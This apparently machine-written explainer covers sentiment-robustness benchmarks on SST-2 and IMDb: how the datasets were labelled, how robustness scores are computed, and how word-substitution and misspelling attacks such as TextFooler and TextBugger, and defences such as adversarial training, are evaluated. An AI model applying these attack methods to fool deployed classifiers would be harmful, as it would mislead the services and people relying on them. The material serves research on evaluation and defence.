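# Robustness benchmarks on the SST-2 and IMDb sentiment datasets: what they measure and their known limitations

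## The two datasets and how a robustness score is calculated

A sentiment classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, usually "positive" or "negative", according to the opinion the text expresses. Researchers score the classifier on labelled texts by counting how often its answer matches the label. Robustness concerns how that count changes when someone swaps a word for a synonym, adds a typing error, rewrites a sentence to mean the opposite, or brings in reviews from another source.

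Much of the research on this question uses two collections of English film reviews. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences. IMDb, the Large Movie Review Dataset of 2011, consists of whole reviews from the Internet Movie Database. Both come from Stanford University, and Andrew Ng and Christopher Potts worked on both. Papers on these datasets use "robustness" for at least five things: accuracy under a deliberate attack, accuracy guaranteed by a proof, accuracy after edits that change the meaning, accuracy on reviews from other sources, and consistency in a language model's answers when the wording of its instructions changes. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. All five depend on the same texts and labels, and some problems with the scores come from how people produced that data.

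### How the treebank came about

SST-2 is based on a collection of 10,662 Rotten Tomatoes review snippets that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published in 2005. Half were labeled positive and half negative, based on the site's own "fresh" and "rotten" marks. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) rebuilt this collection in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* to study how the sentiment of a sentence arises from the sentiment of its parts. They argued that a classifier can ignore word order on long documents and rely on a few strong words such as "awesome". On single sentences, that approach had not passed 80% accuracy for several years.

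According to the supplement to their paper, Socher and colleagues went back to the original web pages to recover the capital letters that the 2005 version had lost. They also removed leftover markup and 57 reviews in foreign languages, which left 10,605 snippets. They then ran a parser, a program that splits a sentence into two phrases, and each phrase into two smaller ones, until only single words are left. Some snippets contained more than one sentence, so the parser produced 11,855 trees, one per sentence. The trees contain 215,154 distinct words and phrases.

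Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each of these phrases. They saw ten phrases at a time, drawn at random from the whole collection so that surrounding text would not influence the ratings. For each phrase, the worker moved a slider with 25 positions from "very negative" to "very positive". In the instructions, the researchers described the task as "highly subjective" and told workers they had no right answer in mind. Socher and colleagues report an average variance of 9.7 on the 25-point scale. This is probably the variance among ratings of the same phrase, which would make the standard deviation about three positions, slightly less than the distance between neighbouring named marks on the slider. Most workers chose one of five of these marks and seldom used the extremes, so the published treebank has five classes.

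The two-class version merges the two positive classes and the two negative ones, and drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total. This leaves 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development (choosing settings and comparing versions of a model) and 1,821 for the final test. The classes are nearly balanced. Potts (2022), in teaching materials on the treebank, counts 3,610 positive and 3,310 negative sentences in the training set, and 444 positive and 428 negative in the development set.

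The cutoffs for "neutral" are a matter of convention. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017), which describes a competition, scored each sentence from 0 to 1, labelled those below 0.4 negative and those above 0.6 positive, and discarded the rest. This left 6,921 training sentences, one more than in the original paper. A snippet from the supplement, "Light, cute and forgettable", has an average rating of 0.6, exactly on the border. The snippet beside it, which calls its film one of the greatest of its kind, averages 0.93. A two-class label hides this difference, and a small change of wording will probably push the first sentence across the border more easily than the second.

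### How the IMDb set came about

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, built their dataset after finding a weakness in an older dataset of 2,000 film reviews, also by Pang and Lee (2004). Maas and colleagues looked up the film behind each review and found that 1,299 of the 2,000 reviews shared their film with at least one other. Of the 406 films with several reviews, 249 had only positive or only negative ones. In the usual split, about half of the test reviews had a training review of the same film with the same label. A classifier could therefore score well by learning that a certain character's name goes with praise, without learning much about how people praise films.

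To guard against this, the new dataset includes no more than 30 reviews of any film and uses different films in the training and test sets. The file that accompanies the data, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, explains that the limit of 30 exists because reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings.

The IMDb labels come from the reviewer's star rating of the film, from 1 to 10. Reviews with a rating of 4 or less are negative, those with 7 or more are positive, and those with a 5 or 6 are left out of the labelled data. There are 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, with equal numbers of each label overall, plus 50,000 unlabelled reviews with ratings of every kind. The dataset has no development set, so anyone who wants a fixed one has to set aside some of the training reviews. Maas and colleagues instead chose their settings by cross-validation, which means holding back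 each part of the training set in turn.

Stanford's official download page, *Large Movie Review Dataset*, describes the IMDb reviews as "highly polar", so robustness scores on IMDb measure how models handle strongly opinionated reviews. This is less true of SST-2, which also excludes neutral sentences but keeps some lukewarm ones, such as "Light, cute and forgettable". Each labelled IMDb review's file name includes its star rating (for example, "200_8.txt" is review 200, with eight stars), so a researcher could check whether an attack succeeds more often on seven-star reviews than on ten-star ones.

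### A reader's impression and a writer's rating

Both datasets use the labels "positive" and "negative", but the labels mean different things. SST-2 labels come from a few readers who judged each sentence without seeing the rest of the review. IMDb labels are the reviewers' own verdicts on the films, and nobody checked whether readers of the text would reach the same verdicts.

Socher and colleagues collected new labels from readers because the review writers' labels could be wrong for individual sentences. Their supplement quotes this snippet: "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." Rotten Tomatoes had marked it "fresh" because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. That mark describes the sentence poorly, though it may well be a fair summary of the review.

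Maas and colleagues used the writers' own ratings and, to reduce ambiguity, excluded reviews with ratings above 4 and below 7 out of ten. A rating equivalent to three stars out of five, or six out of ten, would therefore have been excluded. A whole review also gives a classifier far more to go on than a single sentence from it. However, the cut-off is based on the rating, not the text. Someone can spend most of a review admiring the photography and the music, then give the film three stars out of ten because the plot made no sense. The review is labeled "negative", which is correct for the rating even though most of the text is praise.

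This matters for robustness because every score counts errors, and an error means something different in each dataset. On SST-2, the classifier has disagreed with a small panel of readers, while on IMDb it has wrongly predicted whether the writer's rating was above or below the gap. The difference grows when someone alters the text. Researchers can show an altered SST-2 sentence to new readers and repeat the original measurement, but they can't do this with an altered IMDb review because the writer never rated the film in those words. They can ask readers whether the review still sounds positive, but that is a new kind of label. A later section covers whether altered texts keep their labels and how many labels were wrong in the first place.

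### GLUE, and why the training file has 67,349 rows

Most researchers now get SST-2 from GLUE, a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built it to test whether one model could handle a range of tasks, from judging grammar to recognising paraphrases. The test labels are hidden, so teams upload their system's answers to a website, which returns a score for each task and an overall average. Many robustness papers instead use the 872 development sentences as a test set, which causes problems that a later section examines.

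GLUE's SST-2 differs from the treebank's two-class sentences in one respect, which is easy to see when the sizes stand side by side.

| Dataset | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank, five classes | 8,544 | 1,101 | 2,210 |
| Treebank, two classes | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 |
| SST-2 in GLUE | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 |
| IMDb | 25,000 | none | 25,000 |

The development and test sets are the same size as before, but the training set is almost ten times larger, at 67,349 rows. The treebank has only 11,855 sentences in all, and the additional rows are phrases from those sentences. Only 6,920 two-class sentences are available for training, so at least 60,429 of the rows, or roughly 90%, must be sentence fragments.

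One annotated tree from the supplement, for the sentence "Dark and disturbing, but also surprisingly funny.", shows how a single sentence yields several examples. The sentence has nine tokens (the units into which the parser divides a text), counting the comma and the full stop. A tree that always splits in two has 2*n* − 1 nodes for *n* tokens, so this one has 17. Each node has its own label. The whole sentence is positive, "disturbing" is negative, and "surprisingly", "funny" and "surprisingly funny" are all positive. Ten nodes, including "Dark" and "but", are neutral and are left out, so the sentence yields seven two-class examples. GLUE's rows are examples of this kind, such as "funny yet", labelled positive, and "overbearing and over-the-top", labelled negative.

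The usual descriptions of the file are misleading. Wang and colleagues write that the task uses "only sentence-level labels", which fits the development and test sets but cannot be true of the training set, which they list in their own table as having 67,000 examples. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, repeats their sentence directly above the exact row counts. In October 2025, *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* still described the dataset as consisting of sentences and gave the number of training examples as 67,349.

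Some papers report a different number of two-class training phrases from GLUE's 67,349. *Cell-aware Stacked LSTMs for Modeling Sentences* (2018) reports 98,794 training items and describes training on all phrases and evaluating on sentences as the convention. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) gives 76,961 labels but uses only the 6,920 sentences in its experiments. Repeated phrases explain part of the variation. Potts finds 318,582 nodes in the training trees when counting every repetition, which is also the five-class total behind the figure of 98,794. After removing duplicates, he has 42,672 positive and 34,944 negative items, or 77,616 in total. GLUE's file is still about 10,000 rows smaller, so removing duplicates does not fully explain its size. Most papers just write "SST-2", but *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) sensibly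 uses two names, SST2-S for training on sentences and SST2-P for training on phrases.

Training on phrases as well as sentences has improved accuracy. It raised the accuracy of Socher and colleagues' own model on whole sentences from 79.8% to 85.4%, and two older network designs gained 4.2 and 2.9 points. The gain was smaller for BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) reports 53.0% with sentences and 55.1% with phrases on the treebank's finer-grained labels. These are old models, and the size of the effect may differ for current ones. But if one paper trains an ordinary classifier on 6,920 sentences and another trains a supposedly robust one on 67,349 rows, comparing their results mixes the effect of the defence with the effect of the extra data.

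The rows of the SST-2 training file are far from independent, since "funny", "surprisingly funny" and the whole sentence containing them are separate rows. A researcher who splits the file at random to get a private development set will put pieces of the same sentence in both parts and get an inflated score. As Potts points out, the treebank also separates punctuation and endings from words, so "isn't" appears as "is" and "n't", and its tokens differ from those of ordinary written English. An attack that inserts normally spaced text therefore changes the format as well as the words.

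### Three scores from one experiment

Suppose a classifier labels 820 of the 872 development sentences correctly. An attacking program then makes altered versions of each of those 820 sentences and sends each version to the classifier, which returns a label. Each such request is called a query. Researchers limit the changes in advance by setting a perturbation budget, such as three words per sentence or a list of permitted synonyms. The search on a sentence ends when the classifier returns the wrong label or the program runs out of permitted changes or queries. In this example, the attack succeeds on 492 sentences and fails on 328. Researchers calculate three scores using the number of correct answers before the attack, 820, and after it, 328.

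| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 820 right before the attack, of 872 | 94.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 328 right before and after it, of 872 | 37.6% |
| Attack success rate | 492 turned into errors, of 820 | 60.0% |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of all examples that it gets right both before and after the attack, so the 52 sentences it misread at the start count against it. The attack success rate leaves those 52 out and asks what share of the originally correct answers the attack destroyed. The three are tied together:

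robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

With the numbers above, 0.940 × 0.40 = 0.376. When a paper reports only two of the scores, readers can calculate the third. Each percentage also depends on its denominator. The 492 sentences lost to the attack are 60.0% of the 820 attacked but 56.4% of all 872, and the 328 that survived are 40.0% of those attacked but 37.6% of the whole set.

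The different denominators can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second classifier gets only 760 sentences right and still gets 319 of them right under the same attack. Its attack success rate is 58.0%, better than the first classifier's 60.0%, but its robust accuracy is worse, at 36.6%. The second classifier had fewer correct answers to lose, and a paper that reported only the attack success rate would make it look more robust than the first.

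A more extreme case is a program that answers "positive" to everything. By Potts's count, it is right on 444 of the 872 development sentences, so its clean accuracy is 50.9%. Rewording a sentence never changes its answer, so its attack success rate is zero and its robust accuracy is also 50.9%. Both scores are better than those of the classifier with 94.0% clean accuracy, though nobody would want to use the program. Readers therefore need the clean accuracy alongside any robustness score. An accuracy of 50% also has no special meaning under attack, where many classifiers score well below it.

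Robust accuracy also depends on the attack. A more thorough search, a larger budget or more queries will usually find more errors in the same classifier. A search can fail on a sentence even though a permitted change it never tried would have worked, so 37.6% is an upper limit on this classifier's accuracy against the best possible attacker with the same budget. Certified accuracy, which a later section explains, gives a lower limit by counting only the examples that provably no permitted change can turn into errors. The robust accuracy calculation also assumes that the original label is still right for the altered text.

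The smallest possible change in a score depends on the size of the dataset. With 872 SST-2 sentences, each sentence accounts for 0.11 percentage points. On the full IMDb test set, as Maas and colleagues note, a difference of 0.1 points amounts to 25 reviews.

### Why these two datasets became standard

Some of the reasons are practical. With two labels, an attack has only one wrong answer to target, and a lay reader can judge whether a text's sentiment has changed from positive to negative. Both datasets are free to download, and TensorFlow lists GLUE's SST-2 at only about seven megabytes. Software libraries load SST-2 with a line or two of code. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.sst2* hard-codes the dataset's three row counts.

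Testing robustness takes much more computation than testing accuracy. An attack that sends 100 queries for each of 820 sentences needs 82,000 predictions, while a plain accuracy test needs 872. Researchers also want to repeat the attack test with several attacks and defences. A small fine-tuned model, which is a pretrained language model trained further on examples of one task, can do this on modest hardware. Short sentences reduce the computation further, although text length also affects how the results compare, as a later section shows.

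Earlier results were probably the main reason researchers chose SST-2 and the data behind it, and each choice built on the one before. Socher and colleagues say they picked Pang and Lee's snippets because others had already compared several methods on them. *SentEval* (2018), a toolkit for testing numerical representations of sentences, chose its tasks by "what appears to be community consensus" and included SST-2. Wang and colleagues built GLUE from existing datasets that researchers had implicitly agreed were interesting and difficult, and they kept SST-2 despite noting that many of SentEval's tasks were close to sentiment analysis. In 2025, *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* called SST-2 a standard benchmark.

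None of these decisions concerned attacks on classifiers. When Maas and colleagues called IMDb "a more robust benchmark", they meant that a classifier would gain less from memorising film titles and that results on 25,000 test reviews would depend less on chance. Researchers studying altered inputs adopted the two datasets because they were well known, cheap and already had many results for comparison.

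Researchers also use SST-2 to test the effects of poisoned training data, where an attacker adds examples to the training set so that the trained model misclassifies any text containing a chosen word or phrase. The scores above instead measure how a trained model handles altered input texts.

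## Accuracy under word and character changes

In the worked example above, one attacking program failed on 328 of 872 sentences, which gave a robust accuracy of 37.6%. Researchers would rather know how many sentences would survive every attacker who kept to the same budget. Call the classifier *f*, a text *x*, its label *y*, and the set of all permitted versions of the text, including the unaltered one, *B*(*x*). The quantity they want is then

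robust accuracy in theory = share of examples for which *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *B*(*x*)

An example counts as correct only if the model classifies every input in *B*(*x*) correctly, so this measures worst-case accuracy, which is much stricter than average accuracy over ordinary rewordings.

Researchers can't calculate accuracy under word and character changes by testing every altered version of a text. Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text with *N* words, each with *M* possible substitutes, has (*M* + 1)ᴺ − 1 altered versions. Eight replaceable words with 50 substitutes each give about 46 trillion. Researchers therefore run a search that tries a few hundred or a few thousand versions, and they count the examples for which it finds no version that the model misclassifies.

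Because the search covers only part of *B*(*x*), the measured score is an upper bound on the theoretical score.

### TextFooler on one sentence

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known word-substitution attack. The attacker can't inspect the classifier but can send it texts and receive a label with a confidence score for each class.

One sentence attacked with TextFooler reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." An LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text word by word, labelled it negative. After TextFooler replaced three of the twelve words, the LSTM labelled it positive. The three replacements below are real, but the confidence scores and the order of the steps are invented to show how the search proceeds.

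The program first ranks the words by importance. It sends the full sentence to the classifier and gets a score of 0.96 for "negative". Then it deletes one word at a time and sends each of the twelve shortened sentences. Without "contrived" the score drops to 0.71, so that word's importance is 0.25. Without "cast" it drops to 0.95, an importance of 0.01. If deleting a word flips the label, the program also adds the amount by which the other class's score rose. With two classes whose scores sum to one, this doubles the word's importance. The program then discards very common words, here "the", "in", "are" and "from", which leaves eight to work on.

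TextFooler looks up substitutes for the top word. Each word in its vocabulary has a vector, a list of numbers, and related words have similar vectors. Ordinary word vectors often place opposites close together, because people use "good" and "bad" in the same kinds of sentence, so Jin and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. TextFooler selects up to 50 of the nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.7 (1 means that two vectors point the same way).

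The first of two filters removes substitutes with a different part of speech from the original word. The second puts each remaining substitute into the sentence, converts the sentence to a vector with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network, and rejects the substitute if the meaning seems to have changed too much.

The program sends the classifier every version that passes. If any versions flip the label, the program keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the score most and moves to the next word.

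| Replacement kept | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| contrived → engineered | 0.80 |
| situations → circumstances | 0.61 |
| totally → fully | 0.43 (the label flips) |

If the program tries all eight words without flipping the prediction, the attack has failed and the sentence counts towards robust accuracy. The search takes at most 413 queries (one for the original, twelve for the deletions and 50 for each of the eight words), so it tests only a tiny fraction of the 46 trillion versions.

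Jin and colleagues describe the second filter in two different ways. In the text, they compare each altered sentence with the original. In the algorithm listing, they compare it with the latest altered version, which would let the meaning drift a little at every step. Attacks implemented from the same paper could therefore differ in strength.

Most of the accuracy loss in Jin and colleagues' attack comes from how it ranks the words to change. When they changed the same proportion of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on short review sentences was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. A classifier can therefore handle synonyms for randomly chosen words fairly well and still fail badly when an attacker uses its scores to choose the words.

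### What a greedy search misses

TextFooler uses a greedy search, which takes the best step available and never goes back. It can miss two replacements that have little effect separately but flip the predicted label together. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tried to avoid this with a genetic search, which keeps many altered versions of a review and combines them.

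Their program starts by making 60 versions of the text, each with one word replaced. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms, and finds up to eight of them. A language model keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words, and the program uses whichever of these most raises the score of the wrong label. If none of the 60 versions flips the label, the one with the highest score for the wrong label goes into the next round unchanged. The program builds each of the other 59 by choosing two versions from the current round, with higher-scoring versions more likely to be chosen, taking each word at random from one or the other, and making one more replacement. The attack fails if no version flips the label within 20 rounds, or if the program has changed more than 20% of the words.

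Alzantot and colleagues tested this on 1,000 IMDb reviews, cut to 100 words, that an LSTM had classified correctly. For comparison, they applied the same replacement step greedily, one word after another. The greedy attack succeeded on 52% of the reviews and the genetic attack on 97%. Since the LSTM's clean accuracy was 90%, its estimated robust accuracy would be about 43% with the greedy attack alone and under 3% with the genetic attack.

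The greedy program that was compared with genetic search had no ranking step, so that comparison doesn't show that genetic search is better than TextFooler. Jin and colleagues compare the two attacks directly, reporting success rates of 99.7% for TextFooler against an IMDb LSTM and 97.0% for genetic search. But the second figure is identical to the one Alzantot and colleagues published for their own LSTM and their shortened reviews, so it was probably copied from there. If so, the two figures come from different models and from reviews of different lengths.

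### Spelling changes

An attacker can also misspell a word instead of replacing it. TextBugger (Li, Ji et al., 2018) combines both methods. On a long review, it runs the target model on each sentence separately, discards sentences whose label differs from the review's, and starts with the one that has the highest confidence score. Within a sentence, it ranks words by the effect of deleting them, much as TextFooler does.

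TextBugger makes five candidates for each important word, each with a different edit: inserting a space, deleting an inner letter, swapping two adjacent inner letters, replacing a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, or replacing the word with one of its five nearest neighbours. "Foolish" can become "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". The program keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most. The attack ends when the label flips, and fails if the text's similarity to the original falls below 0.8.

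Misspelling works especially well on classifiers with a fixed dictionary, the usual design when TextBugger appeared. These classifiers give every word outside the dictionary the same "unknown" vector, so replacing a letter in "terrible" with a digit hides the word from the classifier, while a human reader hardly notices. BERT splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so a misspelled word becomes a series of odd fragments.

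In one set of tests, Li and colleagues let TextBugger use the classifier's internal calculations to rank the words. Against a convolutional network, another older design, it succeeded on 90.5% of IMDb reviews and 85.1% of short review sentences. Random edits to a tenth of the words succeeded on only 1.3% and 1.5%. Results for ordinary typing errors are therefore a poor guide to errors that an attacker has selected, and a claim that a model is "robust to typos" should state which kind was tested.

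TextBugger also worked against commercial services without that inside access. It succeeded on all the IMDb reviews against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment tools, and on 70.1% against Google's. DeepWordBug, an earlier misspelling attack, succeeded on 43.6% against the same Google service. These results apply only to the 2018 versions of the services, and the companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problem.

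### Results for BERT on sentences and reviews

For short texts, Jin and colleagues and Yoo and Qi used MR instead of SST-2. MR contains the Pang and Lee snippets from which the Stanford Sentiment Treebank was built, with Rotten Tomatoes' own marks as labels. MR results are at best a close substitute for SST-2 results, though papers sometimes treat them as the same.

The table gives results for TextFooler against BERT, each on 1,000 test examples. It includes figures from *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which compared defences on IMDb. Values marked "≈" follow from the formula that links the three scores.

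| Source | Texts | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | ≈ 86.6% |
| Yoo and Qi | MR | 85.4% | ≈ 7.2% | 91.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | IMDb | 90.9% | 13.6% | ≈ 85.0% |
| Yoo and Qi | IMDb | 94.0% | ≈ 14.1% | 85.0% |
| Li and colleagues (2021) | IMDb | 92.1% | 10.3% | 88.8% |

The results agree fairly well. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT of that period kept between 7% and 14% of its answers, whether the texts were sentences or whole reviews. Older networks did worse. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the LSTM's accuracy on IMDb fell from 89.8% to 0.3%.

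Newer attacks improve mostly by needing fewer queries, since success rates were already close to their maximum. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) present an attack that does most of its searching in advance. They took 200 frequent words from the IMDb data, attacked reviews containing each word with a modified TextFooler, and recorded which replacements flipped the label. From these they built two scored lists, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy", for example, helps flip the label of a positive review, but the reverse replacement does little to flip the label of a negative one. To attack a new review, the program applies up to 30 of the highest-scoring replacements, then undoes any that were unnecessary.

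On 1,000 IMDb reviews, this attack succeeded 99.70% of the time with an average of 27 queries. Enhos and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easy to attack. They also built the lists from the full IMDb collection and improved them with 2,000 practice attacks on test reviews, so some of the reviews in the final test may have helped shape the attack. Without the practice attacks, the success rate was still 98.51%.

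Enhos and colleagues also ran eight older attacks on the same model. The weakest, BAE, uses a language model to propose substitutes and succeeded on 55.31% of reviews. The strongest, a population search called SememePSO, succeeded on all of them. The attacks draw on different substitutes, so they don't all search the same *B*(*x*). Still, anyone who tested this model with BAE alone would have thought nearly half its correct answers were safe.

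### Training a model on attacked texts

The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which researchers attack some of the training texts, keep the original labels, and train the classifier on the altered texts along with the originals. Early attempts helped little. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the IMDb training set and found that the retrained network classified nearly all of those reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's robust accuracy on MR only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

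One obstacle to adversarial training is computing time, because the classifier changes as it learns and new attacks have to be generated against it. Yoo and Qi designed a faster attack, A2T, for this purpose. It ranks words by how strongly each one affects the error, which it calculates in a single forward and backward pass through the network instead of deleting words one by one. It also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder with a smaller network. Attacking 1,000 IMDb reviews took about 6,000 seconds with A2T, compared with about 17,300 with TextFooler.

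Yoo and Qi trained BERT for one pass over the ordinary data and then for three more passes, attacking a fifth of the training set before each one. In those passes, training minimised

error on the original texts + *α* × error on the attacked texts

with *α* set to 1. They then attacked the finished models with A2T and with four attacks that had played no part in the training. The table shows attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

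| Attack | IMDb, ordinary BERT | IMDb, A2T training | MR, ordinary BERT | MR, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| PSO | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and PSO is the same population search as SememePSO. On IMDb, the defence helps against all five attacks, and clean accuracy rises slightly, from 94.0% to 94.5%. On MR, it helps very little except against A2T itself and, to a lesser extent, PSO. If Yoo and Qi had tested only with their own attack, as earlier papers on adversarial training usually did, the defence would have looked useful on both datasets. The MR results, which are the relevant ones for SST-2, are discouraging.

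### Attacking the defended model, or reusing old texts

Researchers can test a defended model in two ways. In a direct attack, a program queries the defended model and adapts to its output scores. In a transferred attack, researchers check whether texts that fooled another model also fool this one. A transferred attack takes much less computation and gives much higher accuracy.

Yoo and Qi tested BERT models with A2T training on both reused adversarial texts and direct attacks. On IMDb, the A2T model correctly classified 93.96% of 1,000 texts with which TextFooler had fooled the ordinary BERT. A direct TextFooler attack on the same kind of model succeeded on 66% of the texts the model had classified correctly. On MR, the A2T model classified 57.56% of the reused texts correctly, but a direct attack succeeded 90.6% of the time.

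The reason is that TextFooler stops as soon as one particular model changes its prediction, so the text it produces is usually only just past that model's decision boundary. Another model, even one trained on the same data, has a different boundary. Jin and colleagues found that an ordinary BERT with no defence correctly classified 90.2% of the IMDb texts made against a convolutional network and 87.9% of those made against an LSTM. Its accuracy under direct attack was 13.6%.

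Enhos and colleagues also proposed a defence that looks for known harmful replacements and reverses them. On texts from a TextFooler attack, it reached an F1 score of 97.4 (F1 combines two kinds of error, and 100 is the best value). Those texts came from their earlier attack tests, so the attack was not adapted to the defence. The score is therefore the same kind of result as Yoo and Qi's 93.96%, and it gives no reason to think that the defence would withstand a direct attack any better than A2T training did. Enhos and colleagues report a score of 99.4 against their own attack, but there the defence reverses changes from the same list that the attack used, which a real defender would seldom have.

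### Comparing defences on equal terms

By 2021, each new defence tended to arrive with its own choice of attacks and settings. Li and colleagues tried to settle which defences worked in their benchmark of that year by running eleven of them under the same conditions. They fixed four limits for the attacker:

- The altered text had to keep a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder.
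- Each word could have at most 50 substitutes.
- On IMDb, the attacker could change at most 10% of the words.
- The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues found that genetic and other population searches were slow and performed poorly within the query limit, so they used three greedy attacks. They also gave the attacker and defender separate synonym lists, although the lists still overlapped a good deal.

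All the defences below used BERT. Robust accuracy comes from 1,000 IMDb reviews, and clean accuracy from the whole test set.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Adding attacked texts to the training data | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| DNE | 90.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
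| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

During training, FreeLB adds small changes to the word vectors, in whatever direction increases the error most, without altering the words themselves. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own variant, which drops the limit on the size of these changes. DNE trains on blends of a word's vector and its synonyms' vectors. SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly changed copies of a text and combine the answers.

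Which defence is more accurate depends on the attack. DNE beats RanMASK by six points under TextFooler but loses to it by nine under BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest substitutes. A paper that used only one of these attacks could have found either defence better, depending on which attack it used.

Li and colleagues claim that FreeLB++ wins by a large margin under every attack. Their table supports this under TextFooler, but under BERT-Attack FreeLB++ leads SAFER by only 1.4 points. With 1,000 reviews, chance can move a score near 40% by about three points either way. Li and colleagues also chose the settings for their own method but ran the other defences with the settings from the original papers. These problems don't affect the finding that the best defence of 2021 still lost more than half of its correct answers to a greedy search.

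### Why scores from different papers disagree

Some of Li and colleagues' most useful tests use AG News, a dataset of news items sorted into four topics. These tests concern choices that robustness papers usually report only as minor details.

Robust accuracy depends partly on whether the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. When Li and colleagues gave SAFER the attacker's synonym list, its robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. DNE gained more, rising from 28.7% to 44.9%. Papers that used the same list for training and attack therefore reported higher accuracy than a defender without that list could expect.

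How the defence reports its answer has an even bigger effect. SAFER can either average the confidence scores from its many copies of a text or report the share of copies that vote for each label. With the same underlying network, its robust accuracy was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting. The copies nearly always agree, so with voting the reported score hardly moves when an attacker changes one word, and a search that depends on small drops in the score has no signal to guide it. Permitted changes that flip the label may still exist. This is the clearest case here of a robustness score rising because the search got worse, and Li and colleagues accordingly recommend averaging for comparisons of this kind.

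The filters also matter, though less. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity filter, BERT's robust accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDb. A2T's filters are much stricter than TextFooler's, which is probably the main reason it fooled an ordinary IMDb model only 42.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% for TextFooler.

Attacks with the same name can differ between papers. TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 85.0% of IMDb reviews in Yoo and Qi's experiments and on 99.01% in the 2025 experiments of Enhos and colleagues, who lowered the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.7 to 0.5. The gap is much larger for PSO, which succeeded on 43.8% in the first paper and 100% in the second, where it averaged more than 100,000 queries per successful attack. The smaller training set in the second paper may also explain part of the difference,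 but the published numbers alone are not enough to separate these causes.

A comparison between two defences is convincing only when the same researchers attack both directly, with the same program and settings. Comparing a new result with a figure copied from an older paper is rarely useful.

### An attack that never succeeds

An attack success rate of 0% does not by itself show that a model is robust, because the model's accuracy may already be low without an attack. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports a 0% success rate for BERT-Attack against RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, and calls RoBERTa's resilience "exceptional", although its clean accuracy was 35%.

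According to their description of the experiment, Gidatkar and colleagues tested BERT and Flan-T5 on SST-2 but RoBERTa on SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, so the RoBERTa result doesn't belong in a table of SST-2 scores. The description may be wrong about RoBERTa, because its inputs averaged 8.7 words, the same as BERT's, and a SQuAD question normally comes with a whole passage. The paper also gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 35% in one table and 20% in another.

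If the texts were SST-2 sentences after all, an accuracy of 35% would be worse than guessing, and the 0% would be as uninformative as it was for the program that always answers "positive".

The sample is also very small. RoBERTa classified 7 of 20 examples correctly, and BERT-Attack tried only those 7. An attack that works on 35% of examples would still fail on all seven about 5% of the time. If clean accuracy had been 20%, there would have been only four attempts, and four failures would not be surprising even for an attack that works half the time.

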